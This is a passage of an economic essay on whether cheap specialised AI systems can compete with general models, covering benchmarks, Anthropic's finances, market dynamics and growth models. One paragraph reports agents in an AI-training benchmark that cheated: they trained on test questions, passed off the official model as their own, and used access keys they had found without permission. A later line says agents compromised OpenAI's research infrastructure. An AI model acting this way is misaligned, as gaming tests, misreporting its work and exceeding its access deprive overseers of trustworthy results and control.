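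Specialised systems can save more money on easier work. In 2025, Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that small models could handle most of the requests that AI agents make, because these are usually narrow and repetitive. They based this on projections rather than measurements from a working system, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in how firms run AI.

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a working home-automation system in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*. Nvidia supported the study with hardware. The system calls a language model for five kinds of step: recognising the type of request, classifying it in more detail, choosing device commands, planning longer automations and writing code for them. The step is already known at each call, so the developers can choose a model for each step in advance and don't need a router to assess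 individual requests. The table shows some of the results on 280 test cases.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Fees for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 for every step | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| The best local model for each step | 91.8% | $0 |
| One local model for every step | 90.7% | $0 |

Choosing device commands accounted for 81% of the fees because each request included a list of every device in the building, but a mid-sized local model got 95.7% of these cases right. Local models were clearly worse than Claude only at writing code.

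The researchers then tested three arrangements in a real installation. They excluded three requests that ran into unrelated software problems. Of the remaining 43, Claude alone handled 39 correctly, the mixed arrangement also handled 39 for 28% of the fees, and local models alone handled 35. One person judged the results and knew which arrangement had produced them.

Running a system locally requires somebody to buy a computer. The mixed arrangement saved about 3.8 cents per request. If the computer cost $4,000, the savings would cover it after about 104,000 requests, or nearly six years at 50 a day. A household would struggle to justify the purchase on savings alone, but a company that shared one computer among many homes might be able to.

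Average accuracy also hid a serious fault in some small models. When a user asked for a device that the building didn't have, one of them issued a command anyway in 87% of cases, usually to some other device. This might only be annoying with a lamp but could be dangerous with a door lock.

The local models were all small general models with narrow instructions and no extra training for home automation, so the developers saved money without paying to train anything. To be worth building, a fully specialised model would have to improve on this setup, not just on the most expensive general model.

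### AI agents that train other models

If general systems can build specialised ones, the development cost and the delay could both shrink. Yang and colleagues' $20 searches are an early example, but they changed only the software around a model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can train the model too. The agent receives a small model that has learned from text but has not been trained to be a useful assistant. It has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to make the model as good as possible at one test.

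The table shows results from *TrainExplorer* (2026) for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The official version is the assistant that Qwen's developers made from the same starting model.

| Test | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions correctly | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 70.1% |
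| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

Without further training, the model averaged 4.5%, so the agent achieved about four fifths of the official version's improvement. The agent beat the official version only at calling software functions, where the answers have a strict format that a program can easily check. It did worst at creative writing, where quality is much harder to measure. The agent also has an advantage in this comparison, because it can concentrate on one test at a time while the official version has to handle every kind of task.

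Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions, submitting the official version as their own work, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Training on the test questions would be especially damaging for a firm, because the new system would pass its test and then fail with customers.

Training a model that scores well is only part of building a specialised system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research its agents can do. In November 2026, the company reported that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing complex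 code for running finished models. An agent with these strengths could produce an accurate model that costs too much to run, although a developer can often use existing software to run it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Supervision and security are therefore part of the development cost, even if an agent does most of the work.

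Cheap development would matter most for small tasks. In the break-even example, a task with 10,000 queries a year instead of 10 million would save only $416 in total if prices fell fivefold each year. That is too little to justify hiring an engineer, but a $60 search for a better harness could pay for itself. The firm would still need examples with known answers to guide the search and test the result. Yang and colleagues used about 100 for most tasks. If each took $5 of someone's time to prepare, 100 would cost $500, more than the specialised system would save.

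## Who holds the market for general systems

Most developers of specialised systems start from another company's general model. How much that company earns from their work depends on its market position. It might have the best model, the most customers and revenue, or profits that competitors cannot take away, and it can have any one of these without the others.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. Users still had a better experience with Opus 4.5, because Anthropic had built better software around it for long tasks. *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026.

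OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has the largest direct consumer audience in AI, but the company had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the filing it had to publish shows a leading developer's finances in unusual detail. The table uses Sacra's summary of the filing, with some figures for the first two quarters calculated from its totals.

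| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of those costs | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term deals, which costs much more than long-term capacity. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The title of SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* is therefore correct by this adjusted measure,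 but not when those costs are included. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, so it is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

The cost of serving customers is a better guide to whether selling access to a model can be profitable. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put this cost at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The growth rates they report imply it was nearly 90 cents a year earlier. They also report $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, which is hard to reconcile with Sacra's total of about $8.9 billion for all computing in those six months. By either account, most of the computing went into developing future models.

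Anthropic sells its current models for much more than they cost to run, then spends most of the difference on developing their successors. If it stopped developing new models, its profit would jump, but customers would soon have cheaper alternatives because open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. A profit that depends on having a newer model can last for years, but only if the company keeps paying for the research.

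*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an opinion article, doubts that the business will ever be sustainably profitable, even without training costs, because customers can run many free models themselves. Anthropic's serving costs are low enough at current prices to be evidence against this, but competition is pushing prices down. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion overall because customers used its models much more.

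### Users, tokens and dollars

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. Weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one.

Anthropic relies much less on consumers. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of its revenue, and roughly 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

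Open-weight models look strongest when measured by the amount of text they process. In August 2026, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were open-weight. That month, DeepSeek overtook Google as the company whose models received the most requests. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to choose between models, so they are probably quicker than most to try a cheap one. The figures also exclude direct purchases, such as a bank buying from Anthropic.

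A large share of tokens can bring in a small share of spending. If open-weight models processed 80% of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would receive 29% of the spending. In 2026, The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* reported in a headline that Anthropic and OpenAI's share of AI start-ups' revenue had risen to 89%. That figure excludes Google and other large companies, so the two firms' share of the whole market is smaller.

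### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model in September trailed the closed leader by only three points on a general index and cost 60% as much. Buyers still choose closed models partly for their quality on difficult work. On a test of professional work, Claude Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it should win about 63% of comparisons between the two. That could easily justify a higher price for a business, since a better contract or financial analysis may save far more than the model costs.

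Mozilla also surveyed developers, of whom 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The difficulties developers named most often were infrastructure costs (27%) and security, privacy or legal compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

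Many buyers may therefore be paying for somebody else to run the model, keep it secure and produce the documents their lawyers want. Other companies can sell those services using an open-weight model. Fireworks, for example, runs Kimi K3 on American servers and promises not to keep customers' data. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume may have grown since.

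Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has an interest in presenting these obstacles as solvable. Its survey does not show how much extra buyers would pay for a closed model if an open one were equally easy to use.

### How often the leading model changes

In 2023, OpenAI had a clear technical lead with GPT-4 and held most of the market. By the end of 2024, more than a dozen developers had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

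The lead in Epoch AI's capability scores passed between companies about six times from April 2025 to April 2026. In July, OpenAI's o3 lost it to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI regained it with GPT-5 in August, then lost it to Google in November and again in February, regaining it within a month each time. Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while the uncertainty range for each model's score spans about ten points.

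Anthropic never led in general capability during that year, but its revenue grew very fast. It concentrated on programming, the work customers pay for most. A general capability index does not give that work extra weight. Cloutier and colleagues credit Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with starting growth that added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue after May 2025.

Quality can still affect sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' in usefulness. He mentions several unpopular Claude releases and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out only in September, so it can explain at most the last few weeks of the quarter.

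Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the previous period that Cloutier and colleagues studied. When releases are this frequent, a company can fall behind and still keep its business. So far, the leader has changed while the same small group of companies has stayed near the front, as Barnett expected. This gives little reason to expect a permanent lead, but a system that greatly speeds up its developer's own research could change this pattern, and none of these companies has one yet.

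### Testing the hundredfold prediction

Barnett predicted in 2023 that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have effectively no market share. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough test of this prediction.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Compared with Grok 4 | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/104 | 145.8 |
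| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1/8 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/119 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/86 | 148.2 |

The prediction looks wrong if the leader is whoever used the most compute. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B in the same month as Grok 4 and came within two points of it with about a hundredth of the compute. DeepSeek was behind the leader in compute by a factor of 119 in December, but eight months later it received more requests on OpenRouter than any other developer. By then it had released newer models, which may have used more compute.

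However, Grok 4 was an inefficient leader. GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 used 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, so neither comparison tests a hundredfold gap. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and has none for most closed models released in 2026. The available evidence suggests that developers about tenfold behind in compute can have many users, and that nobody has properly tested Barnett's prediction against an efficient leader.

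The estimates also cover only the compute that went into each model. Companies spend more on experiments that never become products, and followers benefit from some of the leader's experiments without paying for them. Epoch AI thought these benefits probably could not make up for a tenfold difference in compute. But a follower doesn't need to close the whole gap to win customers. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored about 20 points higher, mostly because methods had improved in the two and a half years between them.

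MIT IDE (2026), a brief from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that gaps will matter less over time because each additional dollar of training compute improves a model less. Models with little compute, which it calls "meek", would then approach the best ones. This is most likely for tasks with a natural limit on quality. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a hundredfold advantage in compute is almost useless for sorting post. For designing a drug or running a company, there may be no limit near today's performance, and a small improvement could be very valuable. Barnett's prediction could therefore fail in most markets and still hold in some of the most valuable ones.

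### What protects a leader

Computing power is the market leader's most obvious protection, because a competitor can copy a method in months but may wait years for a data centre. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with roughly half due before 2031. These contracts secure capacity that competitors might otherwise buy, but they also oblige Anthropic to keep paying if demand falls.

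Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic itself has. Herrera and Kahn report that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September 2026, customers had signed contracts worth $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing and leases over the following year. It now offers discounts to customers who sign contracts for several years with a minimum spend.

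A company could gain a stronger advantage by using its best model for its own research before selling it, because it could then build the next one sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If Anthropic succeeds, market share among ordinary customers may become a poor measure of who is ahead, because the most important use of the model would be inside the company.

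A company with many customers can also learn from how they use its products. This is one of the feedback loops in Sytsma's RAND model, but in practice customers have to permit it or at least tolerate it. Mowshowitz lists data retention as one of Fable's problems in the third quarter. A law firm or hospital that cannot let its supplier keep records may instead run a model on its own machines, and the developer then learns nothing from that use.

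Distribution is easier to keep. Google can add Gemini to its search engine, office software, Android phones and Chrome browser, and it runs Gemini on chips it designs. Someone who already writes documents in Google's software might use Gemini because it is there, even if another model writes slightly better. Anthropic sells partly through other companies' cloud services and through consultants such as Deloitte, which has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. The cloud companies can offer competing models to the same customers.

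Anthropic has also tried to gain trust by promising to keep advertising out of Claude, after OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT. There is little evidence on how much this is worth. Large organisations care about security and legal compliance, but any serious competitor can obtain the same certificates.

### What wears a lead away

Followers can hire a leader's staff, reproduce its methods and train on its models' answers, which helps explain why they stay only months behind. Because customers can switch easily, the leader loses sales when a follower matches its technology. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them when a new release changes which is better at a particular task.

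Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, so existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. This measures how much more those customers are using the models. It isn't evidence of lock-in, because a customer can increase its spending ninefold this year and move half of it to OpenAI next year.

Switching should get harder as companies give AI agents more access to their records and software. A firm that moves an agent to a new model has to repeat its tests and may have to rewrite instructions that worked only with the old model. Yang and colleagues' small models needed different instructions and tools, but finding them cost little. A general system could also do much of the testing.

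### Limits on copying and computing

The leading American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. If a developer trains a cheap specialised system, such as a small translation model, on a general model's answers and the two compete, the general model's owner can use the contract to stop the developer, or can sell the developer permission to train on those answers.

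Such a ban is hard to enforce. The distilled model discussed in the first section learned from 800,000 samples. If each were 5,000 tokens long, they would cost about $80,000 at the $20 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for text from Claude Opus 5.5. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford that and could spread the purchase across many accounts. The supplier might notice unusual patterns in the requests, but many legitimate customers also send large batches of similar ones. A contract also does not bind anyone who never signed it, such as a developer who finds the answers on a public website.

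Enforcement also costs the supplier sales. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so copying may account for only a small part.

The US government has restricted followers' access to computing as well. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been using them in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

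Longer gaps between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If Moonshot AI's models are two months behind on release, releasing them every year instead of every six months would raise the average lag from five months to eight. The effect could be larger, because less computing power might also mean weaker models. But customers could use another developer's open-weight model while they waited.

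The rule does not restrict American open-weight developers such as Meta, which has released Muse Spark Open. Their models would limit what closed developers could charge even if every Chinese company fell further behind. Restrictions on Chinese computing might therefore increase the American lead over China without giving any one American company lasting profits.

### Who earns the margin on specialised systems

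Cursor, which sells software for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Customers pay Cursor, which gains more control over how the model works and what it costs to run. Several companies can earn money from a product like this: the seller, the developer of the open-weight model, the company whose machines run it and the chipmakers.

Suppose an application firm charges $1 for a task and pays 50 cents to use a closed model. If it switches to a specialised system that is built on an open model from Moonshot AI or DeepSeek and costs 15 cents to run, its margin rises from 50 to 85 cents. The closed developer loses 50 cents of revenue, and the open model's developer might receive nothing, since anyone can download the weights. If other firms use the same weights to build equally good products, competition will push the price down and customers will get most of the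 saving. The application firm keeps the extra margin only if it has something that competitors lack, such as records of how programmers correct the model's mistakes.

Open-weight developers have begun to claim a share. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open that require companies that run the model as a service to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Courts have tested few of these terms. Other developers, including DeepSeek, let anyone sell access to their models without paying them. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, but a host with spare computing power could undercut it with the same model.

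Some companies may release weights without expecting to profit from them directly. Lambert notes that large companies want the products that complement their own to be cheap. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud computing could gain more from extra demand for those services than from selling the model. Closed developers can therefore face competitors whose prices do not have to cover the cost of training.

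Closed developers can respond by selling applications themselves, but this may drive away their customers. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic might still gain overall if it sells enough legal software. But other application firms now have a reason to avoid depending on one supplier, which makes open-weight models more attractive to them.

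The owners of computing power are in a stronger position because they get paid whichever model customers choose. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which was more than OpenAI's whole revenue for the year. Google competes with Anthropic for customers, but it also owns part of Anthropic and has a contract to supply it with at least $121 billion of computing. Cheap specialised systems would reduce the computing needed for each task, though suppliers could still earn more if lower prices led people to automate many more tasks.

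A fully general system could remove much of application firms' current advantage. If the system can build a specialised product in a day, engineering skill will no longer keep competitors out. The firms would have to rely on their data, their existing customers or permission to work in a regulated industry. A hospital group with private records could earn more from a specialised medical system than the company that trained the model does, provided the group didn't have to give those records away to get the system built.

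## What decides the speed and shape of the economic transition

The economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential work allows. A general system might draw up a thousand building plans an hour, but the number of new houses would still depend on how many people could lay bricks and connect the wiring. Economists' forecasts differ largely because economists disagree about how much of this work AI will take over, and how soon.

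### Work that growth depends on

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. A fixed supply of new novels or handmade furniture, for example, wouldn't stop growth, even if people love them.

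In Restrepo's model, the amount of computing needed to replace an hour of human work differs from task to task. AGI makes that amount finite for every task, though it may still be too large to be worthwhile. Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

Suppose AI does everything except deliveries. Replacing an hour of a driver's work would take 100 units of computing, but the hour is worth only as much as 20 units, so people still make the deliveries. As computing power grows, the economy makes far more goods but can't deliver any more than before, so an extra delivery becomes more valuable. Once the driver's hour is worth more than 100 units, automating deliveries becomes worthwhile. Every bottleneck task eventually reaches this point, but making furniture by hand may never do so, because an extra chair doesn't keep gaining value.

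If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing that would replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing. Before full automation, extra computers are of limited use without extra people. Afterwards, the two simply add up. If *H* is 100 and *Q* is 1,000, doubling *Q* raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100. By the time *Q* reaches a million, people contribute about 0.01% of output. Growth therefore follows computing power, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

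The world's computers could take a while to match the combined processing power of human brains. Restrepo cites an estimate, based on 2023 data, that they can do about 10²¹ operations a second. If a brain does 10¹⁵, the lowest figure he uses, 8 billion people do 8,000 times as much, and computing power would have to double 13 times to match them. If a brain does 10¹⁸, it would have to double about ten more times.

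Wages do not fall to zero, because replacing people with computers costs money. If replacing an hour of a lawyer's hardest work takes 50 chip-hours at $2 each, the lawyer can earn up to $100 an hour. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, since they could otherwise withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that computing and labour are the only scarce resources. Workers in a real zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both.

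Restrepo then lets AI do research. Output now grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows 10% and output 30%. The equations imply that wages grow at the same rate as technology, so workers in this example get 10% richer each year while their share of income shrinks. Restrepo finds no growth explosion, but that depends on his assumption that computing power grows at a fixed rate, however large the economy becomes. In Sytsma's model of two economies, by contrast, a richer economy buys more hardware.

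Restrepo's AGI can also do more than a general system limited to cognitive work, because he assumes that computers can control machines that do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if there is even one essential physical task AI can never do, people keep a role however much computing power there is.

### How much the remaining work holds growth back

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up but says little about how long it takes to get there. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the speed in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft whose numbers may change. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. The limit on total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, and when it is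 1 or above, no task is essential.

If AI suddenly did some tasks with infinite productivity, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive labour makes up about a third. The table shows the results of their formula for each share.

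| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. Other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Epoch AI's *GATE* uses 0.61 but allows values up to 0.83, at which unlimited cognitive work would make the economy more than seven times as large. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, and growth projections do depend heavily on this one uncertain number.

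The formula probably understates the gain, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If AI took over office work, some office workers would become carers or builders, and there would be more care and more houses. This would take time, but the effect could be large over a decade or two.

Jones and Tonetti argue that automation helps mainly by moving a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, and in the simulation automation and research speed each other up.

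If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the model rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. In this second case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Something outside the model would prevent infinite incomes, but the result shows that weak links can delay explosive growth without preventing it.

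In the slower case, it hardly matters for the next 75 years whether AI will eventually do 97% of tasks or all of them, because people still do plenty of other work. We could therefore learn little about the final outcome from decades of modest growth.

The historical estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

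In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even the fast scenario, 13% growth by 2040, too slow, and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite weak links if automation advances fast enough.

### Software as an early test

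Programmers have used AI more intensively than most workers, so their output is a good place to look for weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier.

The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows how much more developers produced after adopting all three.

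| Stage of the work | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. But someone still has to review the code and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

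The gains weakened again when the software reached its users. More new applications appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, which included Apple's and Google's, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of new applications had almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

Human work seems to limit output less as the tools improve. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, a third of the combined effect of all three generations of tools. An agent that could review code reliably would remove one of the weak links and might raise the measured elasticity. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers is not a problem. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so despite several checks for this, some of the increase may come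 from people who were about to work harder anyway.

Widespread use of AI for coding had not brought large productivity gains by the end of 2024 either. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that this use had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. Capable coding agents arrived later, so the 3.6% figure is out of date, but the difference between the two groups fits the idea that judgement becomes more valuable when code is easier to produce.

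### Tools that assist and agents that replace

The human bottleneck matters even more in RAND's comparison of two imaginary economies. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates a "Tool World", where narrow systems help people but never work alone, and an "Agent World", where AI can replace any worker and copy itself. In Tool World, AI makes each researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, one AI agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in ordinary production and 1 to 20 in research. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations covering 2025 to 2045.

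| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045, compared with Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

A few runs with explosive growth raise the average output. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 65% larger than Tool World after 20 years. In about 2% of runs, Agent World ended up slightly smaller because its agents were inefficient and it had little computing power.

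Growth in Agent World depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could run and on how much the economy invested in computing. It also rose very steeply when agents made up almost the whole research workforce. In runs where their share reached 90%, Agent World's annual growth rate was more than 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may bring only a fraction of the benefit. But the runs with the highest share also had the most agents, so the comparison doesn't show that a country would gain that much by raising the agents' share from 50% to 90%.

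Tool World and Agent World differ in whether AI can work without people, not in how many tasks each system can do. A program that only processes invoices, with nobody checking it, would not fit the definition of Tool World. Thousands of such programs could replace as many workers as one general system, and the economy would then look much more like Agent World. The RAND figures are therefore poor evidence that an economy of specialised systems must grow slowly.

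Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, that they substitute perfectly for people and that the economy adjusts without disruption, all of which favour Agent World. If agents instead complement people, as they have so far in software, he expects Agent World to grow much more slowly.

### When computing power is scarce

Specialised systems let the same computers do more work, which is one of the factors that mattered most in Agent World. Suppose a general system does everything, and systems that need a tenth of the computing then take over a share *p* of its workload, measured by the computing it uses. If the mix of work stays the same, the computers can do

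1/(1 − *p* + *p*/10)

times as much as before.

| Share moved to specialised systems | Total work from the same computers | Share of computing the general system still uses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 87% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 9% |

Even if the specialised systems needed no computing, moving 60% of the workload to them would let the same computers do only 2.5 times as much work, because the other 40% would still run on the general system. Once the specialised systems are in place, doubling their efficiency would raise total output from 2.2 to 2.3 times the original level, while doubling the general system's efficiency would raise it to 3.8 times. Companies that run general systems would therefore still have a strong reason to improve them after losing most of the routine work.

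The spare capacity does not have to go to the same mix of tasks. If customers wanted no more routine work, the general system could use all of that capacity and do 2.35 times as much as before. Specialised systems that translate text or read invoices might therefore speed up drug research by freeing capacity for the general system to work on it.

Computing power is scarce now, and AI companies are taking a large part of the new supply. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing capacity due to come online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Restrepo finds that an efficient economy would devote a larger share of its computing to research at first than later, because discoveries make all later work more productive. Ordinary businesses might then have to wait for the general system or use something cheaper.

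Scarcity also affects wages. In Restrepo's model, the most a worker can earn depends on how much computing their hardest task needs and what that computing could produce elsewhere. In the 60% example, each unit of computing produces 2.2 times as much, so the wage limit rises 2.2-fold for workers whose hardest task still needs the general system. If that task moves to a specialised system, it needs a tenth of the computing, and the limit falls by 78%.

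### Task by task, all at once, or software first

If computing power is scarce but growing, automation would spread gradually. Restrepo expects firms to start with the tasks that take the least computing to replace. An office clerk might lose data entry first, then invoices, and keep the difficult phone calls longest. In a typical occupation, workers would move into the remaining tasks, and their wages would fall for a time as more people competed for them, though total wages would rise throughout. Slow approval would also make automation more gradual, but hospitals and regulators might start with the safest tasks instead of those that need the least computing.

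On this path, customers and the sellers of specialised systems gain early. People whose jobs consist entirely of easy tasks lose first, but they have time to look for other work. Owners of computers earn the most per machine at the beginning, while computing is scarce, and receive most of the country's income at the end.

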